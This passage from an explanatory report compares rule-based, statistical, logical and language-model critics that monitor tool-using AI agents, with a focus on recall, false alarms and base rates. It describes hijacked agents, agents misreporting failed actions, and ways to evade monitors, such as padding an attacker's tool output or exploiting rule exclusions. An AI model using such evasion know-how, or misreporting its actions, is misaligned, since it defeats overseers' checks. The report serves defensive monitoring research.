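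Rules and solvers face the same danger when a language model writes the rule or translates the policy into logic. Suppose a company's policy is "Get approval before paying any supplier more than $1,000 in a month". The invoice agent takes this as a limit on each payment and pays the same supplier $600 twice without approval. If the agent's model also writes the rule, it may produce

amount > 1,000 → approved.

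Both payments satisfy this formula, which encodes the agent's misreading of the policy, so a solver would approve them. A model from another company might write a better rule, or it might misread the policy in the same way. The results on shared errors make the same misreading plausible, though those studies measured answers and verdicts, not rules.

Testing the rule on sample payments would expose the mistake, as long as someone who knows the policy decides what the verdicts should be. Here, two unapproved $600 payments in the same month should raise an alarm.

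## How do the critics compare on the same runs?

Most of the percentages so far come from separate tests with different agents and faults, so they can't show which kind of critic is better. A fairer comparison gives several critics the same runs. Even then, the critics may receive different information about each run, and no critic can detect a fault that leaves no trace in the information it receives.

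### When a view is enough

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* proves exactly when a view contains enough information. Let b(τ) be the right answer for a run τ, such as "allow" or "block", and let obs(τ) be what the critic receives. A critic confined to this view can be right about every possible run if and only if, for every pair of runs,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

In words, any two runs that look the same must call for the same answer.

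A critic can always be right if and only if runs that look the same to it have the same right answer. A critic gives the same answer to runs that look the same, so if it is always right, that answer must be right for all of them. Conversely, if runs that look the same always have the same right answer, someone could in principle list the right answer for every possible view of a run. A critic that looks up its answers in this list would always be right.

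A critic with a good view of the runs can still be a bad critic, because the list may be far too long to write. If its view is poor, it is certain to make errors, even if it guesses at random, because it would flag both runs equally often.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions, and in the other it goes to an attacker whose account number appears only in an email. A critic given only the final payment can't check whether the account appears in the past transactions.

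Monitors can also make mistakes when their view lacks an identifier. In one experiment from *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, an agent needed approval for an incident before it could send a report about that incident. With the full view, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. When the view left out the incident's identifier, they couldn't tell which incident an approval was for and let one unsafe report through. When the view left out approvals, they blocked both safe requests.

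A critic needs to see more of a run to locate the start of a failure than to detect the failure. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), five frontier models read reduced logs of agent runs, such as metadata alone. They detected failures almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.995, but identified the step where the failure began at most 0.5% of the time.

### Five critics at a support desk

Mohammadi compared five critics on 400 runs with exact labels. The runs come from trajectory-judge, the simulated support desk whose refund tool pays out even without an eligibility check. A script handles each request correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer.

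Mohammadi created each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. Each faulty run therefore has a known fault and a clean original. The set contains 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults.

The first critic is a program with eight rules that check for errors such as invented arguments, wrong refund amounts and refunds without an eligibility check. The other four use language models. In the second, Qwen2.5-14B is given only the request and the final reply. In the third, the same model is given every step and checks each against the procedure. The fourth does the same with Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth runs the third critic three times and takes a majority vote.

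| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 66.7% | 0% | 0.0 |
| 14B, request and reply only | 61.3% | 33% | 3.5 |
| 14B, every step | 85.7% | 0% | 10.4 |
| 8B, every step | 99.0% | 100% | 1.5 |
| 14B, every step, best of three votes | 84.3% | 1% | 30.2 |

The 14B step-checker did best. It raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but with so few runs its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Voting tripled the time without measurably improving the results.

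The 8B model flagged almost every run, faulty or not, but it identified the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. The test used only one prompt and one model of this size, so it can't show whether the model or the prompt caused the false alarms.

### High recall without detection

The reply-only judge's recall of 61% looks close to the rules' 67%, but most of it has nothing to do with the faults. Mohammadi separates the two with a measure called paired discrimination:

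Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

A critic that flags every run scores 0, as does one that flags none. A perfect critic scores 1.

In one type of fault, the customer owes a restocking fee but the agent refunds the full price. The reply doesn't change, so the reply-only judge receives identical text for the faulty run and its original. It flagged 38 of the 50 faulty runs, a recall of 76%. The test also included the originals of 17 of these runs. Among those 17 pairs, the judge flagged 10 faulty runs and the same 10 originals:

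Δ = 10/17 − 10/17 = 0.

The judge's 76% recall reflects how often it flagged refunds of this kind, faulty or not, rather than any detection of the fault. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the order was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. It will therefore appear to have high recall on any fault that occurs only in refunds.

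The reply-only judge's raw flag rates overstate how well it detects faults, even when serious faults are counted separately from silent ones. It flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the end result and 45% of those that didn't, but these figures fall to 39 and 5 percentage points after subtracting its flags on the originals.

Across the 251 faulty runs whose originals were in the test, Δ was 0.83 for the 14B step-checker, 0.81 for the vote and 0.60 for the rules. It was only 0.16 for the reply-only judge and about zero for the 8B model.

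### What each critic missed

The rules and the step-checker had different gaps:

| Fault | Rules: recall | Reply only: recall | Reply only: Δ | 14B, every step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 0% | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Uses an invented product code | 100% | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 0 | 100% |
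| Stops too early | 100% | 100% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 0.16 | 18% |

The rules missed the repeated lookup because none of them required the agent to read the policy. Mohammadi later added a rule requiring the standard order of calls. It caught every case without false alarms, which is unsurprising because it copied the script that had produced the clean runs.

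A real agent followed the script less closely, and the added rule flagged 27 of its runs that the original checks had passed. The agent handed the case to a person more than once in 25 of these runs, did so without checking eligibility in 17, and looked up the customer twice in two. Some runs are counted in more than one of these groups.

A looser version of the rule, which allowed extra calls, still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check. Whether those are false alarms is debatable, because the written procedure requires the check before any money moves, and passing the case to a person moves no money. No one can judge the rule until someone decides whether the procedure also requires the check before passing a case to a person.

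The invented promises were harder for every critic to catch. None of the rules checks the agent's reply, and the step-checker rarely compared the reply with the evidence. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records. The step-checker judged all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence.

The language-model critic had usually read the reply, since 39 of its 41 explanations for these misses mention the reply. It caught all eight promises of a voucher but only one of the 42 promises in the other three wordings, so its 18% recall comes mostly from one wording. Voting across three attempts couldn't help much, because in 32 of the vote's 42 misses, none of the attempts raised an alarm.

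The step-checker also named the wrong type of fault in 29% of the faulty runs it flagged. For example, it often classified an invented product code as the wrong choice of tool. That mistake matters little if a person reads the run, but it could make an automatic repair change the wrong thing.

### More evidence or better instructions?

The 14B step-checker had two advantages over the reply-only judge, since it saw more of the run and had instructions to check each step. Mohammadi separated these by testing all four combinations on the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. The table gives Δ:

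| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Better instructions did not help when the model could not see the steps, as the view theorem predicts, but they made a large difference for some faults when it could. When the model saw the steps but was told to judge only the reply, it still caught every refund with a missing check or a wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

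This test also happened to measure repeatability, because Mohammadi ran it in October 2026, two months after the main test, on a newer version of the software that serves the model. The model and its settings were the same, with randomness at its minimum. The step-checker changed its verdict on eight of the 400 runs, while the reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111. On the four faults that left the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's Δ stayed at zero, but its recall fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, which a company could easily have mistaken for a change in its agent.

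### Faults made by a real agent

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests itself. The eight rules and a check of the end result identified 13 faulty runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The same model then judged the runs:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Passed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 11 of 13 | 18 of 47 |
| Every step | 6 of 13 | 4 of 47 |

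In the same October session, the step-checker caught 88% of the injected early stops (44 of 50) but only 46% of the real ones. Every injected early stop ended with a promise to get back to the customer, which made it plain that the task was unfinished. In the seven real cases the step-checker missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution.

The step-checker's large lead also disappeared. Its flag rate was 38 percentage points higher on faulty runs than on passed runs, compared with a 46-point difference for the reply-only judge. Thirteen faulty runs are too few to rank the two, and the checks that supplied the labels can't detect repeated lookups or invented promises. But the result is still a strong reason not to choose a critic on injected faults alone, because real agents may make different mistakes that are harder to detect.

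Both models are small and date from 2024, so stronger ones would probably catch more of the invented promises and early stops. They would not improve on the zeros in the reply-only column, because there the judge reads exactly the same text for the faulty and clean runs.

### Larger judges and medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* applies the same paired method to agents that handle medical records. It covers 416 faulty runs and six judges, the largest with 120 billion parameters. Judges that saw only the final answer had a Δ of −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. They still flagged 56% of the clean runs.

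When the judges saw the full run, Δ rose to 0.75 and the average false-alarm rate fell to 6%. Much of the improvement came from showing them what the records system had returned, which added 0.39 to Δ compared with showing only the agent's calls.

The study also ran a rule-based checker on the same faults. These are some of the recall figures:

| Fault | Rule-based checker | Judges, on average |
|---|---|---|
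| Right number, wrong unit | 30% | 99% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 95% |
| Skipped a required lab test | 100% | 95% |
| Acted against a lab result | 100% | 78% |
| Reported an order that was never placed | 100% | 80% |
| Misreported a value from the record | 70% | 49% |

The checker was excellent at catching the faults its rules covered but could miss others entirely. The judges didn't miss any kind of fault as completely, but they were less reliable than the checker on several serious ones. The comparison can't measure the checker's false alarms, because every clean run had to pass the checker to enter the test.

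The judges did worst on misreported values, and showing them the agent's reasoning lowered Δ on these faults by 0.18. In a review of 40 runs that judges had passed as safe, nine of the explanations identified a contradiction between the reported value and the record. It can therefore be worth searching a judge's explanations for contradictions even when the judge flags nothing.

The study also gives a rough idea of how common silent faults are without injection. Two agents produced 587 runs that the benchmark's grader accepted. The rule-based checker flagged nine of them, or 1.5%. In each of the nine, the agent was correct to place no order but hadn't looked up the lab result that would justify this. The grader had also accepted all 38 injected runs with a skipped lab test.

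### When the judge has the evidence

Some of the language-model judges' failures come from missing evidence. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two graders with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. Code that read the application's exact state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while a language-model judge matched it on 95. The judge used the same checklist but often had to infer the state from screenshots or a small part of a terminal window.

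A language-model critic can miss safety violations even when it sees the full record of a run. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each agent run and the source code of the rules that define a safety violation. The model still missed 12 of the 27 violations that those rules detected. When it was also given the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs.

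The model had the rule and the evidence but didn't reliably apply one to the other, and it sometimes excused the agent's violations. Code can reliably compare a tool's argument with a forbidden value. The violations the model missed included irreversible actions before confirmation and unauthorised transactions, and the invoice agent could commit both.

This comparison favored the rules, because the 27 violations were the ones they had found. Ye and colleagues therefore had two people review the 12 disputed cases without knowing which system had flagged them. The reviewers' final verdicts agreed with the rules on all 12. This confirms that the judge missed real violations, but it doesn't show how many the rules missed.

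### Statistical critics on the same runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares a statistical monitor with simple checks in code. The monitor learns from healthy runs and tracks the agent's text, confidence and tool use. One of the checks recalculates the agent's reported total from the tool results. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. Together with a check that the agent had made every required call, it caught 96%.

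These tasks suited the checks because each run reported a total that code could recalculate and had a known list of required calls. The monitor needs neither, so it could still be useful for open-ended work where nobody can write such a check.

Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. It caught 55% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its strengths differed from the monitor's. On one set of runs, the judge caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those that had worked from corrupted data. The monitor caught every agent that had worked from corrupted data. The monitor took less than a millisecond per step, including the time to collect its measurements.

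On Naagarajan and Streif's 660 customer-service runs, a language-model judge was worse than a step count at telling failed runs from successful ones. The judge, Mistral-24B, classified 99% of the runs as failures. It was right about 90% of the time because 596 of the 660 runs had failed. But its confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.43, compared with 0.72 for the number of steps. The judge was small and had only one prompt, so this is weak evidence about language-model judges in general. It does show that when most runs fail, a critic can be highly accurate even if it can't tell failed runs from successful ones.

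### The five invoice faults

None of these comparisons includes a logical critic alongside the other three kinds. Mohammadi's rules come closest, because some of them depend on earlier steps. The rule "No refund without an earlier eligibility check" could also be written as a formula in temporal logic.

No study tested the invoice agent. In the table below, M means that a study measured a similar fault or the property itself, and R means that we inferred the entry from how the critic works. The entries assume that the log is accurate, that someone has written suitable rules and formulas, and that the language model sees every step and the relevant documents.

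| | Rules | Statistical | Logical | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no approval | Catch it (M) | Catch it if past runs almost always include approval (R) | Catch it (R) | Usually catches it (M) |
| B: account number from an email | Catch it if the number differs from the supplier record (R) | Usually miss it (R) | Catch most cases, with many false alarms (M) | May catch it, but the email could mislead it (R) |
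| C: 40 lookups | Catch it with a loop limit (R) | Usually catch it (M) | Catch it with a limit on repeats (R) | Catches it if the prompt lists loops as faults (M) |
| D: failed payment reported as done | Catch it if code can compare the report with a record (M) | Catch some cases (M) | Catch it if the translation is right (R) | Varies from near guessing to 80% recall (M) |
| E: wrong invoice | Miss it if the manager approved that invoice (R) | Usually miss it (R) | Miss it if the manager approved that invoice (R) | May catch it (R) |
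| Cost | Time to write and update rules; almost nothing per run (R) | Records of normal runs; little per run (R) | Time to write formulas; model calls if text needs translation (R) | About 1,400 tokens per short run (M) |
| Speed | Microseconds to milliseconds (M) | Under 1 ms per step to 32 ms per plan (M) | Fast on recorded events, slower with translation (R) | About half a second to ten seconds per run (M) |
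| Repeatability | Same verdict every time (R) | Same verdict until someone refits the model (R) | Same verdict, unless a language model translates (R) | 93% agreement on repeats; can shift after a software update (M) |
| Explanation | Names the broken rule (M) | Shows what was unusual, but not why it was wrong (R) | Names the broken formula or gives a counterexample (R) | Easy to read, but named the wrong fault in 29% of detections (M) |

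## What happens when failures are rare or the agent's tools change?

Most of the tests described so far contained far more faults than a company would tolerate. If only 2% of an invoice agent's runs go wrong, a critic with the same recall and false-alarm rate as in those tests may raise mostly false alarms. The critic's recall and false-alarm rate can also change when the agent gets new tools.

### From recall to precision

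Let π be the prevalence (the share of runs that are faulty), R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. Correct alarms then make up πR of all runs, and false alarms make up (1 − π)F. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

AlignmentCheck, a critic released by Meta, is meant to catch agents that attackers have hijacked with hidden instructions. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set.

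Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki tested it in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs from the AgentDojo benchmark and 17.3% of sound ones. If attackers hijack 20 of every 1,000 runs, those rates give:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound runs | 170 | 810 | 980 |
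| Total | 188 | 812 | 1,000 |

Precision is 18/188, or about 9.6%. If half the runs were hijacked, the same critic would have a precision of 84%.

Dividing correct alarms by false ones shows what would help most:

correct alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × R / F.

The ratio of correct to false alarms here is 1/49 × 5.2, or roughly one correct alarm for every nine false ones. Perfect recall would add only two correct alarms per 1,000 runs, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 85 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 17.3% to about 1.8%.

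F1 has the same problem. AlignmentCheck's F1 would be 0.87 if half the runs were hijacked and 0.17 if 2% were. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports recall with the false-alarm rate held below 10% instead. That makes critics easier to compare, but a 10% limit still allows many false alarms. If 2% of runs had faults, a critic that caught all of them with a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 17%.

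Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same argument to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small hypothetical network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so at most 2% of its alarms would be correct. If the detector caught 70% of intrusions, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for more than half its alarms to be correct.

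### Tests full of failures

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of critics that read agent runs. In test sets that included both normal runs and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

TraceAegis, the critic that builds a profile of normal runs, was one of the eleven. It had 93% recall and a false-alarm rate of roughly 6% in a test where about half the runs were abnormal, which gives a precision of 94%. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, the same rates would give a precision of 24%.

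The researchers then measured the effect on their own critics, including a logistic regression classifier. The classifier used how often the agent called each tool, plus ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' outputs. They trained it on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings.

The classifier's AUROC was 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data and flagged 19% of the sound runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every attack caught.

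That figure also depends on which sound runs the test includes. AgentDrift contains "hard negatives", which are sound runs that a critic could easily mistake for attacks. For the invoice agent, one might be a run in which a supplier really has changed banks and the manager has confirmed the new account. The classifier flagged these much more often:

| Sound runs in the test | Share flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
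|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the main test | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

A company can't calculate a critic's precision just from how often its own agent fails. It also has to measure how often the critic raises false alarms on that agent's runs without failures, including the difficult ones.

### When the tools are new

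Tool coverage is the share of an agent's tool calls that use tools the critic saw in training. Abbasi and colleagues lowered it by hiding some tool names from their critics during testing, leaving the runs otherwise unchanged. They compared scoring runs by behaviour alone, by behaviour and tool counts, and by behaviour and tool sequence. The sequence model was a GRU, a small neural network that reads one tool call at a time.

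| Critic | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, all tools hidden | False alarms, all familiar | False alarms, all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Sequence model trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The order of the first three critics reverses, with the sequence model going from best when every tool is familiar to worst when none is. The ranking changes somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so if a company replaced about half its agent's tools, the critic that performed best in its tests could lose its advantage.

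The sequence model represents each tool by a list of numbers that it learns in training, with one extra list for all unknown tools. No training run contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned useful numbers for the extra list. When every tool in a test was new, the model gave sound runs much higher scores than it had in training.

Replacing each tool name with "unknown" 20% of the time during training teaches the model to work without the name and keeps its false-alarm rate low. Its AUROC still falls to 0.794 when all the names are hidden, lower than that of the critic that never used them.

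The logistic regression fails for a related reason. It adds a tool part and a behaviour part to get the logarithm of the odds of an attack. If every tool is new, the tool part is the same for every run. With a whole setting, such as banking, left out of the training data, this constant was between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the estimated odds by five to seven and pushes many sound runs over the threshold. The regression also ranks the runs less accurately. The constant can't change their order, but training fitted the behaviour part to work alongside the tool counts.

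Another critic avoided the "unknown" entry by representing the full text of each step as an embedding, so it handled a new tool name like any other text. It still ranked runs well in settings it hadn't seen, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, but its threshold failed. In three of those settings its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, and in the other two its recall fell from 80% to 35% and 62%.

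New tasks caused much less trouble than new tools in AgentDrift, where all the tasks in a setting share the same tools. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found that new tasks had a large effect in a collection where different tasks use different tools. A critic that used tool names and other metadata had an AUROC of 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, and 0.640 when the test tasks were new. It had partly learned which tools went with which task.

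A new agent model may be easier for a trained critic to handle. *OpenClawBench* (2026) trained a critic on runs from five agent models and tested it on a sixth. The critic's F1 was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when training included the sixth model. Language models supplied the labels, so both scores may be too high, but the small gap shows that a trained critic can still work after some changes.

### From one benchmark to another

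In the hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained critics on AgentDrift and then used them to score recorded runs from AgentDojo. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift. Every critic had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of the sound runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

The hijacked runs could be detected. When the researchers trained the same kinds of critic on AgentDojo and tested them on new tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.996. So the critics trained on AgentDrift had learned patterns that didn't help on AgentDojo.

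Some of these were accidents of how each dataset was made. A critic that counted words and word pairs scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. Its strongest sign of a sound run was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary sound runs in the training data but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. Removing digits hardly changed the score, because many other words also differed between the two groups.

In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attack messages appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the sound ones, so searching for those phrases separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 95% of the runs in which the agent ignored the attack, so the search detects attacks whether or not they worked.

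Attackers can exploit such clues. Hijacked runs in AgentDrift tend to have short tool outputs, and the attacker writes one of those outputs. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the attacker's output, the logistic regression's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence model's fell from 68% to 0%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

AlignmentCheck, which wasn't trained on either benchmark, kept an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It receives the tools' names and arguments but not their outputs, so it can't search the outputs for attack phrases. It probably succeeds because it compares each action with the user's request, which still makes sense when the tools change, though the experiment can't confirm this. The score may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck also relies on informative tool names, and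 hiding them lowered its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765.

AlignmentCheck ranked runs well, but its false-alarm rate differed widely between AgentDojo and AgentDrift. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, it flagged 3.8% of the sound runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% of those in AgentDrift. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. A company that had tested it only on AgentDojo could have expected about 37 false alarms per 1,000 runs and received more than 300 if its own runs were like AgentDrift's.

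Other recent models show a similar spread. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 judged whether an agent had made a decision it should disclose. When they read the raw inputs, their false-alarm rates ranged from 22% to 88% across three sets of 50 samples that required no disclosure.

### Rare faults and new tools for rules and logic

Abbasi and colleagues measured statistical and language-model critics, but not logical critics or the kind of rule sets a company would write. The precision formula still applies to any critic, and other studies supply the rates.

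*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 text patterns that look for suspicious code, such as signs of data theft. The patterns flagged 86% of 108 harmful runs, but also 78% of 108 sound runs of the same tasks. On the harmful runs, the first alarm came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong, so many of those detections were luck. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 95% of the harmful runs and 5.6% of the sound ones.

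The table applies the formula to these critics and to some from earlier tests. It shows the expected alarms per 1,000 runs when 20 are faulty:

| Critic and test | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns, StepShield | 17 | 762 | 2% |
| Five temporal-logic requirements, AgentDojo | 14 | 287 | 5% |
| Logistic regression, AgentDrift | 15 | 188 | 8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 18 | 170 | 10% |
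| GPT-4.1-mini, StepShield | 19 | 55 | 26% |

Only the two StepShield rows are directly comparable, since the others come from different tests. But the table shows that giving the same verdict every time doesn't make a critic precise. The temporal-logic requirements did so badly because AgentDojo doesn't record approvals.

A narrow rule with good records should do much better. If the log includes every approval, a rule against unapproved payments should rarely flag a sound run, however rare the fault is. This is an inference, and confirming it takes a lot of data. Mohammadi's eight rules raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, with their 67% recall, precision at 2% prevalence would be only 27%. A company would need 598 sound runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.5%, by the same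 calculation that gave 59 sound cases for a 5% limit.

A rule that names a specific tool usually stops triggering when the tool changes, as AgentSpec's Slack rules did in the office suite. An allow-list instead blocks every new tool until someone adds it. The formula "no payment without approval" can stay the same, but someone must update the translator to treat the new `send_funds` tool as a payment tool. Otherwise, a logical critic will miss every unapproved payment that uses it. These failures follow from how rules and logic work, but no study has measured them as tool coverage gradually falls. Rules and logic are easier to repair than a neural network because a developer can list the tools that no rule mentions.

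### How many alarms can people review?

At five minutes each, reviewing AlignmentCheck's 188 alarms per 1,000 runs would take almost 16 hours and uncover 18 hijacked runs. If the company had time to review only 50 alarms and picked them at random, it would find about five of those runs. It would find more by starting with the highest scores, provided the critic gives scores that rank the runs well.

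A stricter threshold reduces the work but misses more faults. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a guard model, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, at three limits on false alarms. At 2% prevalence, its average recall would give these results per 1,000 cases:

| False-alarm limit | Recall | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
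|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |

At the strictest limit, most alarms are correct but the guard misses two-thirds of the faults. That could be acceptable for a critic that picks runs for review, but not for the only safeguard on large payments.

The limit on false alarms also has to be set per call or per episode, depending on what each alarm does. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a critic checked each tool call at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls. At least one of these false alarms occurred in 59% of episodes. The figure would have been about 69% if the alarms had been independent, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes. A 5% rate per call may be manageable if each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, but it is too high if each alarm stops the agent.

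A critic's false-alarm rate may be higher on new runs than on the runs used to set its threshold. Gao set thresholds on one group of AgentDojo tasks to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rates on other tasks were 18.7% to 20.0%. An average can also hide higher rates on some tasks. At the 5% setting, one critic flagged 2.7% of sound cases overall but 14.3% of those in the Slack suite, although the Slack figure reflects only two alarms.

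Some critics can keep false alarms under a set limit only by raising no alarms at all. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that sort each unfinished run into a few levels of risk. Successful runs often reached the highest level, so the only threshold that kept false alarms below 10% was one above every level. In 25 of 48 trials, the monitor raised no alarm on any test run. A company that measured only false alarms would have seen a rate of zero and missed the fact that the monitor caught no failures.

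Too many false alarms also change how people respond. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm when about half its warnings are false. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, say that overloaded security analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the software's own scores.

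Analysts also add exceptions, called exclusions, to rules. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a large public collection of security rules. Rule writers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Each exclusion may have been sensible when it was written, but an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of those based on a file's location or name just by choosing a suitable filename.

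The invoice agent's rules could weaken in the same way. Suppose someone exempts a supplier from the account check because it changes banks often and keeps triggering false alarms. If the exemption depends on the supplier's name in an email, a fraudster can use that name too. Tying the exemption to the supplier's database record would be safer, as would giving it an expiry date so that someone has to decide whether the company still needs it.

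## Does combining critics cover their gaps?

A company can run several critics on the same agent. Whether this helps depends on how much their mistakes overlap, how the company combines their verdicts, and what happens to the agent after an alarm.

### Any alarm, every alarm, or one check after another

Suppose two critics each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 20% and the second critic adds nothing. When each has miss rate m and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

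m² + ρm(1 − m).

With ρ = 0.4, roughly the error correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between frontier judges, this comes to 10.4%.

Suppose each critic also flags 5% of sound runs. The company can act on an alarm from either critic, or only when both raise one. With independent mistakes and 20 faulty runs in 1,000, the results are:

| Act when the alarm comes from | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms |
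|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, used alone | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 |
| Either critic | 96% | 9.75% | 19 | 96 |
| Both critics | 64% | 0.25% | 13 | 2 |

Acting when either alarm goes off catches three more faults but almost doubles the false alarms. Acting only when both go off removes nearly all the false alarms but misses seven of the 20 faults.

Running the critics in sequence saves money. If a cheap critic reads all 1,000 runs and a costly one reads only the 65 that the first one flags, an alarm still needs both critics, so the results match the last row. The costly critic never receives the faults that the cheap one missed, so even a perfect second critic would leave recall at 80%. A company can instead block whatever the cheap critic flags and send the other 935 runs to the costly one, which gives the results in the "either critic" row.

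### Two monitors with different evidence

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* presents AgenticRV, a system that runs several monitors on one agent. Its main experiment involves an agent that repairs computer systems and sends incident reports.

A temporal monitor allows a repair only if an approval came within the last six recorded steps and a backup within the last three. It also blocks any report labelled secret, but it receives only the label, not the text. A second monitor, written as ordinary code, reads each report's text and destination. It allows only listed destinations and searches the text for one string that marks a secret key.

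A script made 34 requests, six of them unsafe:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that went through |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 |
| Report monitor only | 2 |
| Both | 0 |

No combination blocked any of the 28 safe requests. The temporal monitor missed a report to an unlisted destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor missed one repair without approval and another whose approval was too old.

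Each monitor missed a third of the unsafe requests but caught all of those the other missed. The experiment was designed to show this, with hand-picked requests and no language model choosing the actions. It confirms that both monitors were needed for these requirements, but a real agent may have faults that both miss.

### Conflicting, late and missing verdicts

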